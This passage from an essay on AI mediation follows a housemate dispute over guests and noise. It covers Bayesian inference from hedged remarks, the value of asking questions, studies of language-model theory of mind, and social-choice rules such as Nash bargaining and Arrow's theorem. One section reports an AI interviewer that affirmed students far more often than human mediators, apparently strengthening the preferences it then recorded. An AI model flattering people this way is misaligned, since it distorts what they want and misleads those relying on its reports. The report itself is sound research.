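The mediator also needs to identify the kind of disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2024), in *LLMs as mediators*, ask whether language models can diagnose conflicts accurately, which includes telling disputes of fact from disputes of value. Ana may believe that voices in the living room don't carry into Chloe's bedroom. If that is the whole quarrel, a phone recording made with the door shut would settle it in ten minutes, and nobody would need to trade anything. If they agree about the noise but disagree about whether one housemate's sleep should limit what two others do in their own home, the recording won't help. A mediator that mistakes this dispute of value for one of fact will keep giving Chloe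 information she already has.

### Preference, satisfaction and welfare

Suppose the mediator predicts that Chloe would accept A, and she does. It has correctly predicted her choice, and perhaps her preference, meaning how she ranks the options beforehand. But that doesn't make A good for her, because she may be wrong to expect that she'll get used to the noise.

Chloe's satisfaction is how she feels about the settlement once she has it, and it depends partly on how the others treated her during the mediation. Her welfare is how well things go for her under the settlement, whatever she expected or felt at the time. She could leave a kind and patient mediation pleased with A and be exhausted two months later. She could also resent an arrangement that serves her well, because Ana got the credit for it.

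Preferences can also include concern for other people. If Chloe ranks A first because it would make Ana happy, and the mediator treats that ranking as a measure of Chloe's own welfare, Ana's happiness counts twice. The mediator would then have a reason to give considerate people less quiet because they are considerate.

Experimenters can check a guess about someone's preferences or satisfaction against what that person reports. They have no similar check for welfare, so most systems learn to predict what people say or choose and use that as a proxy. The proxy is least accurate for people who habitually agree to things that are bad for them.

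The mediators' codes rightly forbid the mediator from correcting for this by overruling Chloe for her own good, because its estimate of her welfare may be poor. It is safer for the mediator to use that estimate to decide what to ask and propose, and to let Chloe decide whether to accept.

### From a remark to an estimate

Bayes' rule describes how a remark should change an estimate of the speaker's state of mind. It combines a prior, the probability of each state before the remark, with a likelihood, the probability of the remark in each state. The result is a posterior, the probability of each state after the remark.

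Take two possibilities for Chloe under A. If she minds the noise, her welfare is 20, as in the table. If she doesn't mind, it is 60. The table shows that she does mind, but the mediator can't see the table. Suppose it starts from a prior of 0.25 that she minds, perhaps because about a quarter of people in similar rooms do. Her expected welfare under A is then

0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50,

which is comfortably above her no-deal level of 40.

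Now she says "it's fine, I guess." Someone who really didn't mind would usually say something warmer, so the mediator gives the remark a probability of 0.6 if she minds and 0.2 if she doesn't. The posterior probability that she minds is

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5.

Although the remark was on its face a yes, it lowers her expected welfare under A by ten points, to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40.

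The new average equals her no-deal level, but she would be either 20 points worse off or 20 points better off than without a deal. A mediator that keeps only the average loses track of these two cases, which are the information it most needs.

The result also depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured and that reasonable people could set differently. With a prior of 0.4 instead of 0.25, the posterior is 0.67 and her expected welfare is about 33, so A looks worse than no deal. If the prior stays at 0.25 but the remark is only twice as likely when she minds as when she doesn't (0.4 against 0.2), the posterior is 0.4 and her expected welfare is 44, so A looks acceptable.

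Language models don't normally work through such a calculation unless someone makes them. They read the conversation and produce a guess, sometimes with a confidence score. The calculation is still a useful standard for judging the guess. It shows, for example, that a mediator should interpret the same words differently depending on who says them, and be less sure after a hedged yes than after a plain one.

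### What a question is worth

The mediator could ask Chloe in private whether the noise would bother her. Assuming for now that she would answer truthfully, the mediator can then adopt A if she doesn't mind and B (guests until 11 pm on four nights) if she does.

| Policy | Group total if she minds | Group total if she doesn't | Expected group total | Chloe's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
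| Choose A without asking | 195 | 235 | 215 | 40 |
| Ask, then choose B if she minds | 190 | 235 | 212.5 | 52.5 |

Asking raises Chloe's expected welfare by 12.5 points but lowers the group's expected total by 2.5, so a system that maximises the total has no reason to ask. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected result of choosing with it minus the expected result of choosing without it, so information that couldn't change the choice has no value. Even if Chloe says that she minds, A still has the higher total. The system would choose A whatever she answered, and the question would only take up time.

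The system is indifferent to the answer because of the rule it follows. It has the right probabilities and applies the rule correctly, so a better theory of mind would not change this.

Other settings would give the system a reason to ask. If A left Chloe at 10 instead of 20 when she minds, A's total in that case would be 185, B would score higher, and asking would be worth 2.5 points on average. If her welfare counted double, asking would be worth 10. But a designer who relies on this has to hope the stakes are always high enough to make the system ask.

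A system that protects each person has a more dependable reason to ask, provided that the designer states the protection carefully. If the rule is that nobody's *expected* welfare may fall below the no-deal outcome, A passes because Chloe's expected welfare is exactly 40, and the mediator may impose an even chance of serious harm on her without asking her. If the rule limits the *probability* that she ends up below 40 to, say, one in ten, A fails because that probability is 0.5. The mediator must then either find out more or choose a proposal that is safe in both cases.

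In that situation the question benefits Ana and Ben too. If the mediator chooses B without asking, to be safe, their combined welfare is 145. If it asks first, they get A half the time, which raises their expected total to 160. They do worse when a cautious mediator doesn't know that Chloe is happy to have guests around.

Real answers are less reliable than this. Suppose that in a private conversation Chloe would object with probability 0.8 if she minds and 0.1 if she doesn't. If she says again that it's fine, the probability that she minds falls from 0.5 but is still about 0.18. The wording matters a lot. "Are you OK with A?" invites the same polite reply as before. Asking her to choose between A and B, with a promise that the others won't hear her answer, gives her less reason to be polite.

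Research on people supports asking others what they want rather than imagining it. *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of 25 experiments in which people judged others more accurately after getting their views directly, but not after being told to imagine their perspective. Language models might differ, but they learned much of what they know about people from people's writing.

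### How well current systems guess

Bergen and Kraus tested an AI interviewer on a dispute much like the housemates'. Each participant played one of three roommates who had to agree on chores, quiet hours and guests. The other two were fictional, and the interviewer knew nothing about their preferences. Twenty students talked to the AI for 8 to 10 minutes, and 18 talked to a professional human mediator.

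The AI consisted of several copies of GPT-4o with separate jobs. One talked with the student. Another read the conversation and estimated 11 things about the student, including their priorities, their emotional state and whether they leaned towards cooperation or competition. A third checked each message before the student saw it, and a fourth wrote a report for a human mediator to use later.

The estimating copy's estimates improved as the conversation went on, and it finished with a root-mean-square error of 0.61, against 0.95 for the human mediators. (This measure gives large misses more weight.) The result is encouraging, especially since the humans were professionals, but the samples are small and Bergen and Kraus report no significance test for the difference. They also don't specify in the main text which answers counted as the truth. And the human mediators had to run the conversation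 while forming their impressions, whereas the estimating copy only had to read it.

The interviews may also have changed how much students cared about the issues. Students rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5 before and after the interview. On average, the ratings rose by 0.20 after a conversation with the AI and fell by 0.36 after one with a human. Bergen and Kraus link this to flattery, because the rate of affirming remarks was 36.6% in the AI's messages and 18.9% in the humans'. An interviewer that keeps telling Chloe how reasonable her wish for quiet is may strengthen that wish, and then accurately record the stronger version.

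In a second study, with 22 students, the researchers instructed the model to affirm less and to challenge vague answers, and the rate of affirmation dropped to 16.8%. The students' trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, though that may be chance because the sample was so small. No negotiation followed in either study, so it is unknown whether the better estimates would have led to better settlements.

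*MIND* (Do, Yoon and Jung, 2026) reports a far more impressive result from a simulation, with 90.2% accuracy at inferring how much a negotiator cares about an item. The negotiators were all copies of GPT-4.1 mini, planning a trip in groups of two to four. Each had a private "willingness" score from 1 to 10 for every preference, with higher scores for things that mattered more, and was told to vary its tone between warm and tough according to the score. A negotiator that received a proposal guessed the sender's score from the tone and arguments, compared it with its own, and decided whether to push, compromise or yield.

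Do and colleagues counted a guess as accurate if it came within two points of the true score. 67.7% of guesses came within one point, and the correlation between guessed and true scores was 0.69 over 359 guesses. They don't report how accurate chance guessing would be, and two points is a wide margin on a ten-point scale. If the true scores were spread evenly, an agent that always guessed 5 would count as accurate half the time. The scores may well have been bunched, because the researchers built each group around at least three conflicts with scores between 6 and 8. An agent that always guessed 7 would come within one point of every score in that range.

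The correlation suggests that the agents picked up something from tone. But the same model had added that signal on instruction, using its own idea of how a person with a score of 8 sounds, whereas nobody has told Chloe to write more sharply the more she cares.

Even a real improvement in theory of mind may not make a system more useful. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied four methods that raise models' scores on the usual tests, in which a model reads a story and picks an answer about what a character thinks. Two of the methods are prompts and two are forms of further training. The researchers tested all four in conversation on Llama 3.1 8B, and all but one of the training methods on the much larger GPT-4o.

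No method produced a statistically significant gain on tasks with a definite goal, such as solving maths problems, editing documents or writing code. GPT-4o did improve on two sets of counselling conversations, and either prompt raised its overall score on one of them from 7.37 to 7.58. The further training significantly worsened the Llama model's ethics scores. In another test, 100 people talked to several versions of a model about problems such as a job crisis and ranked the replies without knowing which version wrote them. They slightly favoured the versions with the prompts, but the differences were far from significant for both models (p = 0.52 and p = 0.94).

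These conversations each had a single user and no dispute, both models are now old, and a mediator has more use for theory of mind than a maths tutor does. Still, the experiment is a good reason to distrust story tests as evidence that a mediator will treat Chloe better, especially since the people in the study couldn't reliably tell the difference.

### Errors that fall on quiet people

Some people say "it's fine, I guess" about everything. If Chloe is one of them, she is equally likely to say it whether she minds or not, so even a mediator that perfectly understands how she talks learns nothing from the remark. By Bayes' rule, the prior stays at 0.25 and her expected welfare under A stays at 50, so A again looks ten points better for her than no deal.

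When a housemate complains at length, the AI mediator can use what she says to revise its estimate of what she wants. If she keeps quiet, it relies on its prior, which comes from other people. This does no harm if she resembles them, but if she is a light sleeper and they are heavy sleepers, the error will be large and will recur in every dispute she has.

A system that treats tone as a measure of need makes matters worse. In the travel simulation, Do and colleagues compared their full method, in which agents adjusted their tone to their scores, with a version in which they did not. With the adjustment, proposals from agents with low scores (1 to 3) won 20.8% of the time instead of 43.9%, and those from agents with the highest scores (9 and 10) won 76.1% of the time instead of 66.2%. When three rounds of voting produced no majority, the proposal from the agent with the highest score was chosen.

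This is sensible as long as tone matches need. The group's total satisfaction, weighted by the scores, rose from 18.03 to 19.96. Among people, however, a soft-spoken housemate with a strong interest would seem to have a weak one. And once Ana worked out how the system decides, she would have reason to sound tough about everything.

One remedy is to ask people what they want where the guesses are likely to be worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to do this in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, though for collecting the data used to train models, not for mediation. A language model predicts which of two replies each person would prefer. The developer can get people's real answers for only some of the comparisons, and has to decide whom to ask about which ones. Ding and colleagues speak of maximising "welfare", by which they mean how accurately the training data represent each person's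 preferences, not how well the person's life goes.

Each person's representation can be scored from 0 to 1, as one minus the average squared error in predicting their answers, with no error for questions they have answered. Maximising the average score can provably leave one group badly represented, even when the same number of questions could have met a minimum standard for every group, because the average doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed among people.

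Their method therefore values a question to a given person at roughly

expected reduction in error × the person's weight × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1).

Here U is the person's current score and ε is a small constant, set to 0.5. The parameter ρ determines how much extra attention goes to people whom the system represents poorly. At ρ = 1 they get no extra attention, because the last factor is always 1. At ρ = −5, a question to someone with a score of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally informative question to someone with a score of 0.9.

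The tests used recorded answers, largely from synthetic personas, and allowed questions on 20% of the comparisons. These are the results for the African personas, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| How the questions were chosen | Average score | Worst-represented tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 81.87 | 77.05 |
| At random | 85.53 | 81.81 |
| Ding and colleagues' method, ρ = 1 | 90.38 | 87.53 |
| With the true answers known in advance | 96.75 | 94.61 |

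The method helped the worst-represented people considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came from finding the comparisons with the largest expected errors. Lowering ρ from 1 to −5, with equal weights for everyone, improved the score of the worst tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four main collections, probably because the scores were already close together. For scores of 77 and 82, the last factor in the formula differs by only about a quarter. In a shared house where Ana has written forty messages and Chloe three, the gap in what the mediator knows about them could be much wider, and extra attention to the worst-represented person might matter more.

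The bottom row of the table shows a harder problem. The method estimates its own errors by comparing its predictions with those of three other models. If all four confidently predict that someone in Chloe's position enjoys company, the expected error is small and nobody asks her. Much of the gap between the last two rows presumably consists of mistakes that this comparison could not detect. A household mediator could guard against them with a cruder rule, such as privately asking each person at least one question about every proposal that affects them, however confident it is of the answer.

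### Correction by the person concerned

The mediator can show people what it has inferred and let them correct it, instead of asking an open question. Zhang and colleagues built ASIDE to do this for couples. Ten couples used it to revisit a real text-message argument that was more than a week old. Each partner first told the system privately what had concerned them most and what their main feelings had been. Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked out the main moments of the argument, usually between 5 and 12, and wrote an inferred thought for each partner at each moment.

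Each person corrected the thoughts attributed to them, and then those attributed to their partner. Neither saw the other's edits until both had finished. The couple then watched a small pixel-art replay of the argument, with the edited thoughts in bubbles, and looked at cards that showed what one partner had felt next to what the other had assumed.

| | Accepted | Modified | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
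| Guesses about oneself (142) | 64.8% | 29.6% | 5.6% |
| Guesses about one's partner (120) | 69.2% | 23.3% | 7.5% |

The 65% in the first row is the share of guesses people accepted, not a measure of accuracy, and the study had no control group. People may accept a plausible sentence because it is already on the screen. They accepted slightly more of the guesses about their partners, whose feelings they knew less about, which may be a sign of this. The model also had each person's own summary to work from. Even with these advantages, more than a third of the guesses about a person's own feelings needed changing.

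Some of the corrections changed the meaning substantially. One woman revised nine of the thoughts attributed to her and explained, "I was really saying the opposite of what I meant." She replaced a grievance the model had inferred with a plea for her boyfriend to say that he cared. She also learned that when he suggested cooling down for a bit, he wanted a short pause, while she had expected a long silence. A mediator working from the chat log would have had little chance of inferring either correctly.

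Wrong guesses were sometimes useful because several participants found it easier to object to a mistaken sentence than to describe their feelings from scratch. One remarked that people "know very clearly what is wrong." Of the less satisfied participants, one thought the system had made the quarrel sound harsher than it was, and another felt that a third party had entered the relationship.

The participants' median confidence that they understood their partner's view rose from 4.17 to 5.33 on a seven-point scale. Nobody checked whether their understanding had improved, so the added confidence could be justified or misplaced. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that taking another's perspective can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

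In an early trial of the system, when people interpreted their partner's feelings before describing their own, some projected their own feelings onto the partner, and some softened towards the partner so much that they no longer described their own feelings as they had been. The researchers therefore asked for each person's own account first. It would probably help if a mediator likewise asked Chloe about her own feelings before asking her to consider Ana's.

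The housemates' mediator could make its guess correctable by privately telling Chloe that it has assumed evening noise doesn't bother her much, and asking whether that is right. She might let this pass too, out of the same habit that made her say "it's fine, I guess." ASIDE addresses this problem by requiring as deliberate an action to accept a guess as to change it, and the mediator could do the same. It should also ask again later, because an answer Chloe gives in the holidays may be useless by the time she has exams. Wang and colleagues drew up recommendations with 26 people who work on AI products, including one that systems must respond to mental states as they change.

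Correction is also open to abuse here, whereas the couples had nothing to gain by misreporting their feelings. Chloe could get a stricter rule by claiming that the slightest noise ruins her week, and Ana could claim that an evening without friends ruins hers. The mediator can compare these claims with what each of them has conceded and how they have behaved, and ask about any mismatch. Zhang and colleagues treat a person's confirmed account of their feelings as authoritative, though open to later revision. That seems right for a mediator too, but it settles only what Chloe feels, and all three of them still have to decide how much her lost sleep should count against Ana's evenings.

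## Choosing a rule for weighing one person's welfare against another's

Suppose the mediator has talked to all three housemates and its figures for them are exactly right. It still needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's welfare into one choice for the group. Four well-known rules give four different answers in this dispute:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
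| Largest total | 195 | 190 | 180 | 159 | A |
| Largest total with nobody below no deal | fails | 190 | 180 | 159 | B |
| Largest product of gains over no deal | fails | 5,000 | 6,000 | 2,197 | C |
| Highest minimum | 20 | 45 | 50 | 53 | D |

As before, A allows guests every night, B allows them until 11 pm on four nights, C allows them until 10 pm on three nights, and D allows them only when all three agree.

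### Adding up everyone's welfare

The utilitarian rule chooses the proposal x with the largest weighted total, w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + w₃u₃(x), where uᵢ(x) is person i's welfare under x, as in Yang and colleagues' formula for assistants with several users. With equal weights, the rule chooses A, because moving from B to A gives Ana 10 points and Ben 20, while Chloe loses 25. The best argument for the rule is that it counts everyone's gains and losses and treats a point as equally important whoever gets it. If the same people have many disputes, and each is equally likely to be in Chloe's place, they can all expect to do better under this rule than under any other.

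The economist John Harsanyi gave a more formal argument for adding up people's welfare in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out its three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. First, each person's ranking of uncertain prospects obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, so a prospect's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible results. Second, the group's ranking obeys the same axioms. Third, if everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group, and if anyone also strictly prefers it, the group does too. Harsanyi proved that, under these conditions, the group's ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities.

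A coin toss between A and D shows why. On average, the toss gives Ana 71.5, Ben 69 and Chloe 36.5. Because the group obeys the axioms, the value it assigns to the toss is halfway between its values for A and D. The group must also be indifferent between this toss and any other prospect with the same expected figures for the three people, so the value it assigns depends only on those figures. A function of three numbers whose value at an average is always the average of its values must be a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

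The theorem leaves the weights open, as Greaves accepts, and the choice of proposal in the shared house depends on them. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1, the rule chooses A when Chloe's weight is below 1.2, B between 1.2 and 3, C between 3 and 8, and D above 8. Harsanyi's second argument was meant to support equal weights. In it, someone must choose a proposal without knowing which housemate they will be, with a one in three chance of being each. A gives this person the highest expected score, 65 points, compared with 63.3 for B, 60 for C and 53 for D. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but argued that people in that position would choose the proposal with the least bad worst outcome, which is D.

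Greaves cites several doubts about the conditions, including an old one from the economist Peter Diamond. If Ben and Chloe both want the only spare concert ticket, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ben. But a group that obeys the axioms can't rank the toss above both possible results, so it can't value the fairness of the toss itself.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. Harsanyi's theory derives the numbers from choices between gambles. If Chloe is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of D and one chance in eleven of A, then C lies ten elevenths of the way from A to D on her scale, as in the table. Sen and Weymark saw no reason to assume that such a scale measures how well her life goes. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was entitled to adopt the gambling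 scale, and the disagreement is largely about words. That may settle the matter for philosophers, but it still matters to a designer that a cautious person and a bold one could lose the same amount of sleep and get different numbers.

### Putting a floor under each person

A mediator can add up welfare and still refuse to propose anything that leaves someone worse off than having no deal. It chooses the proposal x with the largest total among those where uᵢ(x) ≥ dᵢ for every person i, where dᵢ is that person's welfare with no deal. This requirement, called individual rationality, rules out A, and B has the largest total of the remaining proposals.

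The floor suits mediation because the parties can walk out. Chloe would refuse A, so its higher total could not be achieved. Here the floor lowers the total by only 5 points. But the floor does not protect anyone above it. B leaves Chloe 5 points better off than the quarrel does, while Ana gains 40, and the rule would still choose B if Chloe gained nothing. The floor also protects people less when a breakdown would leave them worse off. If the quarrel left Chloe at 20 instead of 40, A would satisfy the floor.

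### Multiplying the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took a different approach, which shares out the gains from agreement. Among the proposals that leave nobody below no deal, the Nash rule chooses the one with the largest product

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × (u₃(x) − d₃).

C gives the housemates gains of 30, 20 and 10, whose product is 6,000. B gives them 40, 25 and 5, whose product is 5,000. The rule depends on proportional changes in each person's gain. Moving from C to B raises Ana's gain by a third and Ben's by a quarter but halves Chloe's. This multiplies the product by 4/3 × 5/4 × 1/2, or 5/6, so B ranks lower. The designer has to exclude proposals with losers before multiplying, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

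Nash didn't start from the product. He asked what two rational bargainers could expect from each other, and imposed four requirements on the answer:

- It can't depend on the units in which each person's utility happens to come.
- No other available deal may be better for both.
- If the bargainers would choose a deal from a large set, they would still choose it after losing some of the other options.
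- If their situations are identical, they gain equally.

Only the product rule meets all four conditions. To prove this, Nash rescales both people's utilities so that the deal with the largest product gives each of them a gain of 1. No available deal can then have a combined gain above 2, because a suitable lottery between that deal and the (1, 1) deal would have a product above 1. Nash then adds imaginary deals to the real ones to make a larger, symmetrical set, still with no combined gain above 2. In that set, equal treatment and efficiency leave (1, 1) as the only choice. Removing the imaginary deals doesn't change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the answer to the real problem. The same reasoning works for three people.

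Nash's proof relies on lotteries between deals. If the housemates would draw lots, the best plan under his rule would be a lottery that picks C with a probability of about 81% and B with 19%. The lottery's product is about 6,050, so they lose very little by choosing C outright.

His example of barter shows how the rule differs from maximising the total gain. Bill and Jack can swap small possessions but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a bat and a ball for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so maximising the total would leave it with Bill. If Bill keeps the ball, he gains 14 and Jack gains 4, for a product of 56. If Jack gets it, they gain 12 and 5, for a product of 60. The product rises even though the total falls by one point, because Jack's gain is so much smaller than Bill's.

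The requirement about losing other options is the most disputed of the four. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives each person the same share of the most they could have gained. If nobody can be left worse off than with no deal, Ana could gain at most 40, Ben 25 and Chloe 13. C gives them 75%, 80% and 77% of those amounts. These shares are nearly equal, so the rival solution also favours C here.

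The Nash rule has a bigger drawback for a mediator, which is that it can give someone a worse deal because the quarrel hurts her more. If the quarrel left Chloe at 20 instead of 40, B's product would be 40 × 25 × 25 = 25,000 and C's would be 30 × 20 × 30 = 18,000, so the rule would switch to B, which is worse for her. This makes sense as a prediction, since people who would be badly hurt by a breakdown do give way, but it is hard to defend as a principle of fairness, especially if Ana is the one making the quarrel so unpleasant.

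### Raising the lowest figure

The rule closest to Rawls's argument selects the proposal with the largest value of min(u₁(x), u₂(x), u₃(x)). Here that is D, which leaves all three people at 53. The best argument for the rule is that nobody can complain of being sacrificed under D, because every alternative leaves someone below 53.

This rule can impose large losses on some people for a small gain to another. Moving from C to D takes 17 points from Ana and 7 from Ben to give Chloe 3, and the rule would make the same move even if it raised Chloe's score only a fraction of a point above 50. It also gives no weight to the welfare of anyone who isn't in last place. Few people would run a whole household this way, though many would accept it for something like access to medicine.

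### Asking what the parties would agree to

Contractualists judge an arrangement by whether the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the Nash product as one possible measure of the mutual benefit of such an agreement. Since nobody can work out a full, perfectly informed negotiation for every decision, they propose that an AI system choose among approximations that need fewer resources.

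In the shared house, the method that takes the least effort is to apply a stored rule, such as "no guests after ten". The system could also ask what would happen if everyone felt free to ignore that rule, or simulate a negotiation among the three housemates. Bringing them together to negotiate takes the most effort. Linking the rule to the agreement behind it shows the system when to make an exception. In one of Levine and colleagues' examples, a town bans noise after 10 pm, but all the neighbours have consented to a late party on New Year's Eve. A system that treats the ban as a stand-in for the neighbours' agreement would let the party continue.

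Formally, the system should choose the method m with the largest expected value of

(product of the parties' gains under the arrangement that m leads to) − (cost of using m).

The formula subtracts a penalty for computing time and the trouble of asking people questions. The system therefore has a reason to ask Chloe what she wants whenever her answer would improve the arrangement by more than the penalty for asking. But subtracting a penalty removes one advantage of the Nash product. Doubling all of Chloe's figures doubles every product, which leaves the ranking of proposals unchanged but changes how they compare with a fixed penalty, so the designer has to choose units again.

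Levine and colleagues tested the idea by giving several language models 240 dilemmas that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. In half of them, breaking the usual rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models instructed to follow rules gave short answers but did badly on these harder cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that first chose between the two methods wrote answers of intermediate length and were fairly accurate.

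The near-perfect score largely shows that models could carry out the procedure, because the researchers wrote the reference answers themselves and treated a simulated negotiation as the way to find them. A mediator also has less need to simulate than an agent acting alone, because it can ask the parties. Simulation would be more useful for deciding which proposal to try first.

### Putting three people on one scale

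The rules rely on different assumptions about the figures. Adding requires that a gain of 10 means as much for Chloe as for Ana. Comparing minimums requires that Chloe at 50 is worse off than Ana at 53. Suppose Chloe simply uses bigger numbers than the others, and the mediator doubles all of hers. B then has the largest total, as it did when her welfare counted double, and also the highest minimum, at 65. C is still the choice under the Nash rule.

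Kenneth Arrow, a founder of the modern theory of group choice, thought it hopeless to compare one person's welfare with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes his view that it "seems to make no sense to add" one person's utility to another's. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends such comparisons on commonsense, conceptual and practical grounds, using Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If one noticeable step counts the same for everybody, Chloe's loss and Ana's gain have a common unit. Nobody can count these steps from a chat log, but people do compare welfare in everyday life, and most would agree that a ruined night before an exam is worse than a cancelled game of cards.

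The usual practical remedy is to rescale each person's scores to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and then add them. If "no deal" is included as an option, Ana's scale runs from 40 to 90, Ben's from 40 to 85, and Chloe's from 20 to 53. The totals are 2.00 for A, 2.11 for B, 1.95 for C and 1.55 for D, so the winner changes from A to B. Chloe's range is the narrowest, so rescaling makes each of her points count about one and a half times as much as one of Ana's.

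This is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on which options are on the list. If the mediator leaves out "no deal", which nobody was proposing, D, at 53, becomes the worst option for both Ana and Ben. The total for B then falls to 1.86 while A stays at 2.00, so A wins again. Stretching also inflates small stakes. If Ben barely cared about guests, his mild preference for A would still count as a full point. Point budgets, such as the 100 points that each side had in the jersey experiment, have a similar weakness, because they give the same total to someone who cares a great deal and to someone who doesn't.

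A mediator often doesn't need an exact exchange rate between people's welfare. Suppose it is confident only that a point of Chloe's is worth between 1 and 2 points of Ana's or Ben's. It can't choose between A and B by adding, but it can drop C and D, which would have the highest total only if Chloe's points were worth at least 3 of the others'. The floor, which excludes any deal that leaves someone worse off than no deal, then removes A. To apply it, the mediator needs to know only that Chloe prefers the quarrel to A, not how her welfare compares with anyone else's.

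### When the mediator knows only rankings

Rankings are easier to get than figures, but they can fail to produce an answer. Suppose the housemates want to choose one night a week without guests. Ana ranks Friday above Saturday above Sunday, Ben ranks Saturday above Sunday above Friday, and Chloe ranks Sunday above Friday above Saturday. Two of the three prefer Friday to Saturday, two prefer Saturday to Sunday, and two prefer Sunday to Friday, so majority voting can't settle the choice, because whichever night they pick, a majority prefers another.

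Arrow proved that no rule, majority voting included, can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists them. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings and always produce a consistent order. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may always get their way.

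Groups can still make sensible decisions under the theorem, and majority voting can still work in a given dispute. The guest proposals run from permissive to strict, and each housemate has a favourite and likes proposals less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and with them majority preferences never form a cycle. Majority voting works in this dispute and chooses A, because Ana and Ben outvote Chloe every time. The problem for Chloe is that rankings don't record how much she loses when the others win.

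Rankings do record that she prefers no deal to A. If the mediator removes A for that reason and then takes a majority vote, it chooses B without measuring anyone's welfare.

Other voting rules avoid the theorem by dropping the condition that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. In the Borda count, a person's last choice gets one point, the next gets two, and so on. A and B tie at 11 points each when "no deal" is on the ballot, but A wins by 9 to 8 when it is removed. Rules that work from rankings, including the one the Habermas Machine uses to choose among draft statements, must drop at least one of Arrow's conditions.

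Knowing how strongly each person feels on their own scale isn't enough to escape the theorem either. The mediator has to compare the scales or add another reference point, as the Nash rule does by measuring each person's welfare relative to having no deal. Arrow and Sen once held that satisfactory group choice required comparing people's welfare. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, accepts that this claim is false on a narrow reading but defends a broader version. The stretched scales show why the question is hard. They require no judgement about who feels more, yet anyone who adds them up has decided that everyone's full range counts the same.

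### When people misstate what they want

The examples so far assume that the mediator has true figures. Suppose it follows the Nash rule and Ben reports his welfare under C as 45 instead of 60. C's product falls to 30 × 5 × 10 = 1,500, so the mediator chooses B. Compared with C, Ben gains 5 points, Ana gains 10, and Chloe loses 5. A much smaller lie would have been enough, since a report of 56 lowers C's product to 4,800.

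Chloe might lie too. If she reports B as 41 instead of 45 while Ben is lying about C, B's product falls to 1,000 and D wins with 2,197. She and Ben then get 53 points each, but Ben would have had 60 if both had told the truth. The group's total drops from 180 to 159.

Under every rule in the opening table, people can gain by some kind of misstatement. When the mediator adds up welfare, they can gain by exaggerating. If all three give their favourite option 100 and everything else 0, the sum only counts first choices, and A wins by two to one. When the mediator looks for the highest minimum, people can gain by understating how well off they would be. Ana can move the choice from D to B by claiming that C and D would both leave her at 44. With a floor at no deal, people can gain by exaggerating their alternatives. If Chloe pretends to have found a room elsewhere that she rates at 51, only D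 is left, and she gets 53 points instead of the 45 she would get under B.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voting rule will sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences if it accepts every possible ranking, always names a single winner, lets at least three options win, and has no dictator. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that involve chance. The only such rules that never reward misreporting are lotteries over procedures that either allow only two possible outcomes or let one person decide.

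There are exceptions when the possible preferences are limited. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked and the rule picks the middle person's favourite, no one can gain by lying. In the shared house that favourite is A, so a rule that gives no one a reason to lie can still produce a result that Chloe would refuse.

The theorem also doesn't predict how often people will lie. Ben needs a fairly good idea of what Ana and Chloe have reported, or his lie might lead to a choice he likes less. This gives a mediator another reason to keep private conversations confidential. Working out the best lie can also require a great deal of computation, which some voting theorists have found reassuring, though it is less reassuring now that Ben can ask a chatbot to do it.

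Payments can remove the incentive to lie about preferences. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each person pays for the loss that their preferences impose on the others. If points could be turned into money, the group would choose A, Ana would pay the equivalent of 5 points and Ben 15, and neither could do better by lying. But these payments don't compensate people who lose from the settlement. The money has to leave the house to preserve the incentives, so Chloe still ends up at 20.

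Suppose the least a claimant would accept and the most a defendant would pay both lie between £0 and £1,000, and each knows only their own limit. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that even in this simple case, no procedure can ensure that they settle whenever a deal would benefit both, while also giving neither a reason to lie, making both willing to take part, and using no outside money.

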